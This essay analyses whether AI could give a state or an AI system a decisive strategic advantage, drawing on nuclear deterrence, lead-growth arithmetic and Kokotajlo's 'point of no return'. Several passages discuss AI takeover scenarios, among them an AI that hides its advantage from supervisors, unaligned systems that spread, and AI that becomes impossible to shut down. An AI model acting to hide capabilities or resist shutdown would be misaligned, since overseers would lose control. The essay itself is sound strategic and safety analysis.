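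Defeating an army also does not amount to ruling a country. Mateusz, a researcher at the group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes two claims that advocates of racing often combine: that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, and that the United States could get it soon enough, in the world as it is, to justify the investment. He accepts that the first may be true but doubts the second, partly because far stronger powers have often failed to subdue weaker opponents. The United States, for example, did not achieve its aims in Vietnam or Afghanistan.

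Iraq is also on his list. The coalition destroyed much of the Iraqi army in 1991 but left the government in power. The United States invaded in 2003 and removed that government within weeks, then spent years failing to establish the order it wanted. Aschenbrenner's example therefore supports the claim that a technological lead can win battles quickly, but not the claim that it brings domination. Aschenbrenner could reply that robotic soldiers and police would make occupation much easier. Mateusz's doubts also concern domination at an "acceptable moral cost", and a holder of the advantage that did not care how many people it killed would face far fewer obstacles.

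### Nuclear deterrence

A rival with nuclear weapons is a harder problem, and Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to solve it. Nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2% of China's, yet its weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger and more skilful side wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. Economic growth, however fast, does not win such an auction. The side that cares more about the outcome is more likely to win, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal.

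A disarming strike or a leak-proof missile shield would overcome nuclear deterrence, but Fearon lists many countermeasures to both, several of which need no advanced AI. A threatened state could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, and randomize routes and timings so that even a superintelligence could not predict them. It could hide weapons in the oceans or smuggle them into the leading state's territory. If sensors made the oceans transparent, it could move its missile submarines into lakes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, adds more desperate measures, such as an enormous bomb that a state could set off on its own soil to contaminate everyone.

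Pimpale's main reply is that even if the defender can counter each new threat, the leader's better research AI lets it overcome those countermeasures faster than the defender can devise new ones. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to become able to carry out a disarming strike. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* similarly predicts that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, and that countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

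Whether this reply works depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt, as Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained to Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. If it does, deterrence is weak for a time, though they doubt that this period would be long. Many countermeasures are cheap and old-fashioned, such as netting over roads and launchers that drive faster, while the leading state has to test new systems and rewrite its military plans before it can rely on them.

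Other states would also notice if the leader filled the sea with sensors or built huge missile defences, and would have time to react. They might not notice if it got better at analysing intelligence it already collected. The most dangerous advantage would therefore come from software, which could improve quickly and in secret.

Fearon accepts that AI could well make a first strike more likely to succeed if a rival left its forces exactly as they are. He expects the rival to respond, but acknowledges that restoring deterrence could be dangerous and expensive. His argument is also limited to states. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, in an earlier RAND study, listed artificial entities that act on their own among the problems that advanced AI poses for national security, and Fearon says he has no considered view on that problem. A threat to destroy cities might not deter an AI system that had no cities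 to lose, though a threat to power stations and data centres could. A foreign nuclear arsenal would also do little to stop a group that used AI to take over its own country first.

### A strike that nobody can rehearse

A disarming strike has to succeed almost completely. Suppose the defender has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Even a 99% chance for each submarine raises that only to about 90%. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor could ruin the attacker.

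Missile defence would considerably improve the attacker's odds. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that the defences would only have to stop what the first strike had missed. Suppose a surviving submarine fires 200 warheads, and each interceptor works only half the time. If the attacker fires fifteen interceptors at each warhead, a given warhead has a one in 32,768 chance of getting past them all, and the attacker has a better than 99% chance of stopping all 200. This would take 3,000 interceptors. The United States has 44 of its main type, according to Pimpale, but an economy with many robot factories could build thousands. The calculation again assumes that failures are independent, which favours the attacker, because a decoy that fools one interceptor would probably fool the other fourteen.

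More importantly, the attacker would not know any of these probabilities. Airlines can measure how often their systems fail because they fly every day. Fearon observes that nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target, so planners would have to rely on simulations built on many simplifying assumptions, and they would have trouble telling whether AI had made the simulations better or merely more convincing. Lalwani asks whether a president, told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, would believe it and launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis.

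This is a strong objection to the idea that the holder would use its advantage, but a weaker one to the idea that the advantage exists. An attack might succeed even though nobody could have known beforehand that it would. The defender could not test whether its submarines had escaped the new sensors or whether its missiles would get through either, so it might give in to a threat that its adversary would not have dared to carry out. Fearon's auction suggests that the defender usually would not give in, at least while its survival was at stake.

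So the first premise needs qualifying. AI could plausibly give one state a decisive advantage over nuclear rivals, but only with a large lead, good security and several years of building, and even then that state would have to gamble. Fewer of these conditions would apply if superintelligence arrived suddenly and provided a wholly new kind of weapon. Fearon thinks such a weapon would have to be something like mass mind control, and he says he has no answer to that.

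### An advantage that builds up gradually

The view also assumes that the advantage arrives at a fairly definite time. Sotala's reasoning makes this harder to believe, because he argues that the ability an AI system needs depends on what it wants. A system that cared only about calculating the digits of pi could use the most destructive method available, while one that cared about the happiness of people now alive would need a subtler method, and therefore greater ability. A system that expected people to destroy it might also attack before it was sure that it could rebuild afterwards. So the same technology could be decisive for one holder years before it was decisive for another.

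Attitudes to risk have a similar effect. In the example of the ten submarines, suppose the chance that any one of them escapes is 20% at first and halves every year.

| Year | Chance that a given submarine escapes | Chance of sinking all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 11% |
| 1 | 10% | 35% |
| 2 | 5% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 78% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 94% |

A reckless ruler who would accept slightly better than even odds could strike in year 2, while a cautious one who wanted at least 90% would wait until year 5. The advantage doesn't arrive for everybody on any one date in between. If the chance of escape halved every month, the same sequence would take five months, and the difference between the two rulers would hardly matter. So the claim that there is a "moment" is much more plausible in a fast takeoff than in a slow one.

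Spreading the advantage over several years does not by itself make it less of a turning point, since a juncture can last for years if its effects last for centuries. But the holder then faces the same question every year with slightly better odds, rather than one great decision, and rivals have all that time to respond. If the odds would have kept improving whatever anyone did, the process is closer to a tipping point, and the causes of the improvement deserve more attention than the day the odds became good enough.

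A reader of Sotala's post suggested an even slower case, in which AI systems take over the economy by becoming better than people at more and more jobs. There would be no attack for historians to date the change by. The view that gaining the advantage is the turning point explains little about such a world, because most of the decisions that mattered would have been ordinary business decisions, made over many years before anyone asked who was in control.

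### An advantage that nobody notices

Rehman thinks governments are unlikely to recognise the threshold when someone crosses it. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, aircraft with special paper filters collected radioactive dust, but some senior officials in Washington at first refused to believe that the American monopoly had ended. Nothing like those filters exists for superintelligence. Rehman expects people to accept its arrival only gradually, especially if it does not resemble human intelligence. He adds that a decisive lead in hiding or finding nuclear weapons may be brief and hard to assess at the time.

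Suppose a state gains the ability to disarm all its rivals in March, loses it in June, and finds out only in September. Nobody decides whether to use the ability, because nobody knows about it in time. Capoccia and Kelemen would count a period as critical even if people considered a change and rejected it, but here nobody considers one. The world would have been very different if the state had known, but that does not make March a turning point. If the state had found out in May, the juncture would have started in May. The important date is therefore when the state learns what it can do, and that may depend more on its intelligence agencies than on its AI laboratories.

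Others may also learn of the advantage before its holder does. A rival whose spying succeeded might see the danger earlier and attack, and an AI system analysing the data might recognise the advantage before the officials who were supposed to supervise the system. This last possibility is the central problem in Bostrom's scenario, because the AI system itself holds the advantage and has strong reason to hide it.

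Mistaken beliefs can have consequences as large as a real advantage. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. A state that feared a rival was about to acquire a disarming strike could attack even if such a strike was technically impossible. In that case, nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage, and the turning point is a war over the expectation of one. This is a problem for anyone who defines the turning point by the holder's capability, but it supports a looser version of the view, that the most important decisions occur in the years around the advantage's expected arrival.

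### Several advantages in turn

In the third hard case, one actor after another gains a decisive advantage, hesitates because it is unsure, and loses the advantage when the next actor catches up. Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale in the 1980s, when, Pimpale reports, many Americans believed their country was close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. A secret government study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States did not attack. Silos were only part of the Soviet arsenal, so the United States at most came close to a decisive advantage, but the episode illustrates how a possible advantage can pass unused.

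If windows like this recurred, there would be no single turning point. Each window would give someone a chance to take control, and the importance of any one window would depend on how many there were. Suppose there are five windows, and in each one the holder has a 10% chance of using its advantage to take control if nobody has yet taken control. The chance that someone eventually does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Making one window completely safe would reduce this to about 34%. Halving the danger in all five, for example through a lasting arms-control agreement, would reduce it to about 23%. In this example, the agreement would reduce the risk more than the wisest possible decision by any single holder, and governments could conclude it before the first window opened.

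In a variation, two actors have the advantage at the same time. This is possible because Bostrom's definition requires only that an actor could achieve domination, and if attack were much easier than defence, whoever struck first might win. Neither would be safe, so each would have a strong reason to use its advantage before the other did. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" in the early days of superintelligence. The first strike would be a definite moment after all, but the actor would be badly placed to choose carefully about the future of the world, because fear of the other side might influence its decision more than its own goals.

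Actors are also less likely to hesitate if they expect to lose their advantage. Pimpale argued in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that a holder willing to act would want to take the first workable opportunity, because competitors might catch up and a later opportunity might be worse. Several advantages could therefore go unused only if doubt about success, or moral and political reluctance, outweighed that pressure every time.

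### Would the result last?

The premise that the holder's choice will persist has two main weaknesses. Amadori and colleagues question whether the winner of a race could keep its own country stable, and the failures Mateusz lists suggest it would have even more trouble abroad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that some of the worst risks from AI continue after somebody wins. An AI system that obeyed its makers might have successors that did not, and a holder who lost control of them would not have decided the long-term future.

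Aschenbrenner's robotic police are one answer to the first problem, since past dictators fell partly because soldiers changed sides. Another is to define the advantage so that persistence follows from it. Pimpale does this by counting an advantage as decisive only if its holder can stop every other actor from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. He reasons that such a holder would eventually dominate the world, even if not at once. This definition makes it much easier to argue that the result would last, but it also makes the advantage much harder to gain. Destroying a rival's missiles once would not be enough, because the holder would need to monitor research everywhere for as long as the order lasted. Under a less demanding definition, someone may well gain the advantage, but its effects might fade within a generation. Anyone who holds that the advantage is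 the turning point has to use the same definition in both premises.

### Can rivals still reverse the result beforehand?

The premise that rivals can reverse any result until one side gains the advantage is also open to doubt, partly because of the dominance doctrine's own claims. Aschenbrenner fears that a country a few months behind could be left behind permanently. If leads grow without limit once AI automates AI research, rivals lose the ability to catch up when that automation begins, which could be well before the leader can defeat anyone.

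Rivals could still steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a serious attack would stop work at a data centre almost immediately. The premise therefore remains true in a narrow sense, because force could still reverse the result. But attacking a nuclear power's data centres risks a war, so a government that could do it might never dare. The rival's decision about whether to attack would then be the last one that could change who wins, and it would come before the leader had a decisive advantage.

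## The case that the outcome is settled earlier: the point of no return

A rival that is afraid to attack the leader's data centres may lose its last chance to stop the leader long before the leader can dominate it. Daniel Kokotajlo makes a general argument about this kind of gap in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), an essay on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Kokotajlo is a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. He argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, rather than the day AI takes over. He defines the point of no return as the time when people who work to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly.

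Kokotajlo wanted to help people choose careers. They often ask when AI will take over, because a plan that needs ten years to produce results is a bad one if the takeover comes in five. He thinks they get the wrong date if they picture a takeover as AI systems ordering people about and monopolising violence, because their work could have become useless years before that. It could even have become useless before events that forecasters treat as milestones, such as a doubling of world output in four years or the release of a superhuman AI system. *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*, a collection of his posts, lists this post among the two most important.

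Kokotajlo supports the idea with a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord about existential risks, such as extinction or an irrevocable collapse of civilisation. Climate change has very delayed effects, so a civilisation could pass the point of no return while daily life still looked normal. Ord concluded that we should focus on "the time of action", when people can still do something, rather than the time of the event. This is good advice for any delayed harm, but AI differs from climate change. Once enough greenhouse gas is in the air, much of the warming follows without further decisions, whereas people or AI systems would still have many decisions to make between a lost race for AI and a lasting world order.

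Kokotajlo argues that the last chance to prevent an event comes before the event itself, because every remedy takes time to prepare and needs people willing to adopt it. With AI, that chance could pass years earlier, since the technology or the politics could become unmanageable long before any system was in control. He concludes that anyone deciding how to spend their time should plan around the last chance.

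Suppose, for illustration, that somebody will release an uncontrollable AI system at the end of 2032 unless something prevents it. A student whose research programme needs six years would have to begin by the end of 2026, and a legislator whose law needs two years would have to begin by the end of 2030. A head of state who could cut the power to the data centre within a day could wait until the last week of 2032. Their points of no return would therefore be years apart, though all three want to prevent the same event.

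The view that the outcome is settled before anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage also requires that, once the people Kokotajlo has in mind can no longer change the outcome, nobody else can or would. Kokotajlo does not state this premise, and his scenarios differ a good deal in how well they support it.

### Kokotajlo's three scenarios

In one scenario, a laboratory has a superhuman AI agent that it has not yet released, and nobody knows how to align it with the goals people intend. Other developers will soon have their own version, and they will release it because there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned system could oppose it. The AI might take years to conquer the world, but Kokotajlo considers the outcome already settled.

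This scenario comes closest to a settled outcome. The holder of the advantage will almost certainly be an AI system, and it will very probably use the advantage. The lasting order will depend on that system's goals, which nobody knows how to choose. The other developers could still hold back, but Kokotajlo predicts that they will not, because nobody can persuade them in time. That prediction could be wrong if, for example, an early test went badly enough to frighten them.

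In another scenario, many weak and narrow AI systems, none of them superhuman, spread through the economy and begin a slow takeoff. Their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for making them safe, and they earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. People who worry about the risk wish they had done more research earlier, or built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

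This leaves open who, if anyone, will gain a decisive strategic advantage, but it narrows what the lasting order could be, since AI systems will occupy positions from which it is hard to remove them. The obstacle to removing them is money, which may be what Stinchcombe called a constant cause, one that has its effect only while it continues. If investors lost heavily or many voters lost their jobs, the opposition to a slowdown could weaken. The people in the scenario may therefore still have a chance to act, though acting earlier would have been easier.

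In the remaining scenario, AI is good at little except persuasion. Powerful factions have the most money and data, so they have the best persuasion tools, and their ideas occupy everyone's attention. Public debate becomes so tribal that no one can persuade any government or AI project to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community working on AI risk falls apart or gets worse at seeking the truth.

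Losing influence differs most from settling the outcome in this case. Nobody has a lead, no dangerous system exists, and the governments that will not listen could still regulate AI for their own reasons, such as fear of a foreign rival. The difference is even clearer in the variant, where a community of researchers quarrels and breaks up. Its members may well lose their influence over the future, but their quarrel does not determine what the future will be.

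| Kokotajlo's scenario | Who gains the advantage | Whether the holder uses it | What lasting order follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI about to spread | Almost certainly an AI system, but not yet which one | Very probably yes | Depends on the system's goals, which nobody can choose |
| AI embedded in the economy | Open, and perhaps nobody | Open | Partly closed, since AI systems are hard to remove from power |
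| Persuasion tools | Open | Open | Open, though precautions against AI are less likely |

### The falling ball and the net

When LessWrong users later reviewed the site's 2020 posts, one reviewer, apparently Zack M. Davis, commented on *The date of AI Takeover*. He accepted that people must intervene before an event to prevent it, but accused Kokotajlo of the mind projection fallacy, the mistake of treating a feature of one's own thinking as a feature of the world. In his view, a point of no return exists only relative to a set of interventions.

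His example is a one-kilogram ball falling with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. The point at which it becomes impossible to keep the ball from hitting the ground depends on what we could stop it with. Suppose we have a net that breaks if the ball hits it too hard. The comment expresses the net's strength as a force, but the calculation requires momentum, which is mass times speed. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can absorb X units can no longer stop it after X/9.8 seconds.

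If someone drops the ball from 100 metres, it lands after about 4.5 seconds with a momentum of about 44 units. A net that can absorb 9.8 units has to catch it within one second, and a net that can absorb 29.4 has to catch it within three. A net that can absorb 45 can catch it at any time before it lands, so with that net there is no point of no return during the fall. The point of no return depends on the strength of the net, so it makes no sense to work it out first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

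The objection matters for AI because people can improve the remedies. A government that can inspect data centres has a later point of no return than one that cannot, and a reliable way of detecting hidden goals in AI systems would delay it further. A forecast that the point of no return will come in 2029 therefore depends on which remedies will exist as well as on how AI develops. Readers who take the date as fixed may give up on work that would have delayed it.

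Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with all of this and had not made the mistake himself. His first sentence already defined the point relative to a "we", which could be a group or even a single person whose influence could shrink drastically. He thought most readers understood this, but offered to describe the idea as a simplified model if he revised the essay. The reviewer was not satisfied, because he expected real-world influence to be too complicated for any one event to mark its end. He thought that if such an event did exist, it would be surprising and need an explanation.

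Kokotajlo's reply saves the concept but requires a second limit. Another commenter pointed out that if "could" covers everything physically possible, there is basically no point of no return, because somebody could always happen to type the source code of a friendly AI. The list of interventions must therefore include only those the group might realistically think of and carry out. Capoccia and Kelemen's rule about counterfactuals has the same purpose.

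The reviewer also contrasted the point of no return with the takeover, a physical event that future historians could date. He is right about a takeover, but whether an actor has a decisive strategic advantage depends on what its rivals could do in response, just as the point of no return depends on what nets are available. Those who say that the advantage is the turning point therefore cannot claim that their date is objective and Kokotajlo's is not.

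### How far back the loss goes

If losing influence is what counts, it is hard to say when the loss began. Kokotajlo himself suggested it might be gradual and might have started years ago. The reviewer thought this possibility should have been the centre of the essay rather than an afterthought. He argued that anyone pessimistic about aligning AI should think most of the loss has already happened. He traced some of it to the founding of OpenAI, and some to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. He thought more was lost because Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer, was not the same person as Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who worried about machines evolving. He even included the ancient Greeks' failure to discover natural selection.

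Another commenter argued that if nobody can align AI, or if building it is much easier than making it safe, then the point of no return was 1837, when Babbage described his Analytical Engine. Perhaps we could have avoided this path if he had kept quiet. The commenter probably didn't mean the date very seriously, because they went on to say that looking for a single moment was a mistake. Still, this reasoning can put the point of no return very early. Babbage is a poor candidate for the real turning point, since other people would very likely have invented computers anyway, and nobody in 1837 could have known what to prevent.

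Kokotajlo answered the reviewer by defining the point of no return relative to the influence a group has now. The group reaches it when it loses most of that influence, however little that is. Earlier losses do not count, even if the group had far more influence five years ago. By this definition, a group that still has some influence cannot have passed its point of no return.

This is the right definition for someone choosing a career, because they can only affect what happens from now on. But it makes the date depend on when they ask. Suppose that a group's influence halves every year, and that the point of no return comes when a tenth of its present influence remains. That takes about 3.3 years from any starting date, so people who asked in 2026 would put it in 2029, and people who asked in 2029 would put it in 2032. If influence instead stayed steady until 2030 and then vanished, everyone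 who asked before 2030 would get the same answer. So the point of no return is a fixed date, in any useful sense, only if influence collapses suddenly.

The definition also doesn't identify which past events mattered most. Suppose a laboratory's early lead determines who gains the advantage ten years later. For a group that forms in the ninth year, that lead is part of the situation, and the group's point of no return is still to come. A historian would want to know how much the lead changed the probabilities, which is the question to ask about critical antecedents. Kokotajlo's concept is for deciding what to do next, and showing that the outcome was settled early also requires the historian's methods.

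### Lost influence and a settled outcome

After the lawyers in a trial finish their closing speeches, they can do nothing more to change the verdict. But the jury has not yet decided, and the verdict may still go either way.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose we measure a group's influence by how much its best efforts would raise the probability of a good outcome, compared with doing nothing. If a group of safety researchers could raise that probability from 50% to 60% today, but only to 51% in three years, it would lose nine tenths of its influence in that time and, on any reasonable reading, pass its point of no return. Yet the outcome would still be uncertain, with a 50% chance of going well if the group did nothing.

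Outsiders might lose their influence in this way when a company or government starts doing its AI work in secret. They could no longer affect who would lead, how the leader would use its systems, or what rules it would follow. Whoever eventually gained the advantage could still have a real decision, such as whether to disarm its rivals or offer them a share of power. The dozen or so men in Turner's account of January 1933 still had a real decision when most other Germans did not.

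The outcome is settled only when the last actor able to change it reaches its point of no return. In the invented example of the uncontrollable system, that actor is the head of state in the last week of 2032, not the student in 2026. The actor that eventually gains a decisive strategic advantage will usually be among the last to reach this point, and may reach it after gaining the advantage. So even if everyone else loses influence early, that doesn't prove the outcome is settled early.

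One way to close this gap is to show that the holder would have no real options, for instance because it had to strike at once or lose its lead. Another is to show that its choice was predictable from conditions that existed before it gained the advantage. The second argument seems most plausible if the holder is an AI system. Its goals would come from its training, and if they stayed the same afterwards, what it did with the world would follow largely from events in the laboratory before it had any advantage. The case that the outcome is settled early is weaker where people remain in charge, because a president or a board of directors could have a change of mind, listen to advisers or be voted out.

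In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo imagined one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AI systems. That would leave roughly ten minds that between them "get to decide almost everything". He said that at present nobody decides what those minds value, because nobody has worked out how to specify an AI system's values. If he is right, these systems may have a great deal to decide, but no human will have chosen how they decide it. The future would be unpredictable, but people who wanted to shape it would be no more able to do so.

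Despite all these objections, the practical lesson for people outside the leading companies still holds. If the holder of a decisive strategic advantage will decide freely, outsiders have to influence who becomes the holder, or the rules that bind it, while they still can. This doesn't mean that the holder's decision is unimportant.

### Later versions of the idea

Kokotajlo soon distinguished points of no return caused by AI from those caused by other events, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, which could end a group's influence before AI does. In his view, forecasts about AI should concern the points of no return that AI causes, while a decision about graduate school should take account of every kind.

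*AI Timelines and Points of No Return*, a 2025 essay, separates two cases that the original definition combines. The hard point of no return comes when AI systems can stop humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could in theory turn them off, but there is "not enough geopolitical will left to do so", perhaps because the economy, the armed forces or people's romantic lives have come to depend on them. According to the essay, the soft point is about as hard to recover from as the hard one and will probably come first.

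The distinction matters because the two cases call for different remedies. After the hard point, only a technical or military solution would help, if anything would. The soft point resembles Kokotajlo's scenario of AI in the economy. One reader objected that political will can disappear and come back, so its absence is an odd point of no return. The reader imagined a Chinese leader deciding that superintelligence had to be stopped and threatening war over it, or voters electing opponents of AI after mass unemployment, although four years between elections could be too long to wait. The author replied that present reluctance is not enough, and that the soft point comes only when AI interests have captured institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern is left. That answers the objection but makes the soft point much harder to reach and to recognise.

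Ross and Woodward (2022), in *Irreversible (One-hit) and Reversible (Sustaining) Causation*, call a causal relation irreversible if undoing the cause does not undo the effect. Sometimes nothing can undo the effect, as when a patient dies or someone burns a letter, but sometimes another remedy can. Taking away the stone does not mend a broken window, but a glazier can replace it. Likewise, switching off persuasion tools might fail to restore honest public debate, while new institutions and a generation of better teaching might succeed. A loss may therefore look permanent to people who consider only its cause, so a claim that the point of no return has passed ought to rule out other repairs too. If an AI system had already disarmed every government, the loss would be closer to the kind that nothing can undo.

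The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* illustrates the gap between a takeover and the last chance to prevent it. It depicts artificial general intelligence by 2027 and a takeover by 2030. In one of its two endings, the people in charge clear an AI system called Agent-4 of suspicion and keep using it. A reader of the essay on hard and soft points identified that decision as the point of no return, because afterwards even the most powerful people could no longer discover that the system was misaligned, or act on the discovery. If nobody had suspected Agent-4, the reader would have put the point earlier, at decisions such as using too little compute to check its alignment.

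On this reading, the decisive event is an ordinary decision about oversight, made by a few people with incomplete evidence some years before the takeover, rather than Babbage's engine or the conquest of the world. This is the most persuasive version of the case that the outcome is settled early, because it identifies an available alternative and explains why that alternative disappears. But it is still a story, and it could have put any length of time between the decision and the takeover. How quickly real chances to change the outcome disappear depends on how fast leads grow, and RAND's work on rivals who intervene too late to restore the balance is relevant here.

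Kokotajlo is still trying to persuade governments to act, so he evidently does not believe that the point of no return has passed. He co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes policies for delaying superintelligence. By the time he discussed it on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

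## How a small early lead can become an overwhelming one

Two actors can stay exactly the same number of months apart while the difference between their AI systems becomes enormous. If capability doubles every T months, an actor that is L months ahead has 2^(L/T) times the capability of its rival. The same six-month lead therefore produces very different ratios:

| Time for capability to double | Ratio produced by a six-month lead |
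|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 2 months | 8 |
| 1 month | 64 |

A small lead can become overwhelming even if the follower never slows down. Suppose AI takes over the research in each of two laboratories once it reaches a certain level, and progress then runs ten times as fast, so capability doubles every 1.2 months instead of every 12. If the leading laboratory reaches that level six months before the other, its capability doubles five times in those six months, making it 32 times as capable as the follower when the follower begins to speed up. The follower is still six months behind, but six months now bring as much progress as five years did before.

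After that, the ratio stays at 32 if both laboratories keep doubling every 1.2 months. It rises further only if growth keeps accelerating. Economists often describe such growth with the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly capability contributes to its own growth. If both laboratories follow this equation and r is above 1, the more capable one grows at a higher percentage rate, so the ratio rises. If r is 1, the ratio stays the same, and if r is below 1, it falls.

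If capability A grows according to dA/dt = A², a leader that starts at 1.2 and a follower that starts at 1 each follow the curve A = A₀/(1 − A₀t), where A₀ is the starting value. The leader is 1.5 times as capable at t = 0.5 and 6 times as capable at t = 0.8, when the two values are 30 and 5, though the follower is always one sixth of a time unit behind. If a unit is five years, a ten-month lead that gave a 20% advantage at the start gives a sixfold advantage four years later. Two months after that, the leader's capability becomes infinite under the equation, so the equation cannot describe a real system up to that point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on what might follow human-level AI, calls sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption.

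These ratios also depend on the scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace on the Elo scale, the usual way of ranking players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, if each equal step in what AI can do requires a doubling of effective compute, a 64-fold lead in effective compute is only six steps. Measuring the lead in months avoids this problem, because the follower reaches the leader's present level on the same date whatever scale we use, but we can't infer from it whether the leader could defeat anyone.

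### Ideas that leak

The arithmetic assumes that the follower stays six months behind, and Kokotajlo once made a mistake about this. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he answered people who expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, with many competitors who trade and steal technology and band together against whoever gets ahead. He thought one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world.

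He argued by analogy with the Industrial Revolution, during and after which a 30-year lead over competitors was plausibly enough to dominate them. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, and he thought a company could keep one for a few years by hoarding its ideas. He suggested that nobody dominated the world during the Industrial Revolution because rivals had decades to steal ideas and a whole economy to steal them from.

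In January 2021, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew the argument, which had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. As an invented example, suppose a project has 300 ideas nobody else has and the field produces 100 ideas a year, so the project is three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas are worth less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 secret ideas. It would have needed the same number for a 30-year lead at the old pace, so speeding up the whole field has not brought it any closer to dominance.

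Kokotajlo compared competing projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart, as in the arithmetic above. The time gap stays constant only if each project relies on its own ideas. If the leader makes 10% of its discoveries itself and gets 90% from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader's distance ahead grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks sharply.

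If doubling speeds up from once a year to once a month, a lead that stays at six months grows from a 1.4-fold advantage to a 64-fold one. But if leaks and public research cut the lead to half a month over the same period, the advantage is still 1.4-fold. So faster progress makes a lead more powerful only to the extent that the leader produces the progress itself and keeps it secret.

Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He guessed that a single corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain one. He also thought that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might take over a government through lobbying and activism rather than fight it. When a reader suggested that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research does, he agreed that this made a decisive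 advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, though perhaps not by enough to offset the shrinking of the lead.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader could also pull ahead through economic growth. Tom Davidson, who researches AI and growth, considered this in a 2025 article, *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* According to the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Davidson emphasises that a country that grows faster than others could become dominant in practice through the size of its economy alone.

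For example, suppose a country that produces a quarter of the world's output grows by 30% a year because of AI, while everyone else grows by 3%. It produces more than the rest of the world combined after about five years, and 90% of the total after about 14, without taking anything from other countries. By then the others are about 50% richer than they were at the start, but they have only a tenth of the world's output to bargain or fight with.

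The difference in growth rates has to last, however. If the other countries also began growing by 30% a year after two years, the leading country's share would rise from 25% to about 35% and stay there. Ratios of output are easier to interpret than ratios of intelligence, but the same question about leaks applies to both.

### Limits on acceleration

The most explosive versions of the arithmetic depend on growth that keeps accelerating for a long time. Ord asks when that could happen if AI does AI research. In a common economic model, r equals 1 + a − b, and growth accelerates if r is greater than 1, that is, if a is larger than b. The number a measures how much research speeds up when there are more AI researchers. It is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The number b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

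Ord's main contribution is to account for the generation time, the time each cycle of improvement takes, from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. An equation like dA/dt = A² leaves this out, because in it every improvement takes effect at once. Ord proves that capability can become infinite by a given date only if the cycles shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit before that date. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, imagined such a process in 1985. If AI did the work of improving computers, each doubling of their speed would halve the time to the next doubling. Doublings that took two years, one year, six months and so on would all be finished within four years.

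Ord thinks real cycles are highly unlikely to become arbitrarily short. Engineers can redesign the software around an AI model very quickly, but better methods of training a model take months to develop, and a replacement for today's chipmaking machines could take decades.

A lead can become overwhelming even if every cycle takes the same time. Suppose each cycle adds A² to A, and the two actors start at 1.2 and 1 as before. After successive cycles the ratio between them is 1.3, 1.6, 2.4, 5.8 and 34, though both values stay finite after any number of cycles. Ord's result therefore makes the most extreme growth less likely, but a follower can still fall far behind. He expects rapid self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything.

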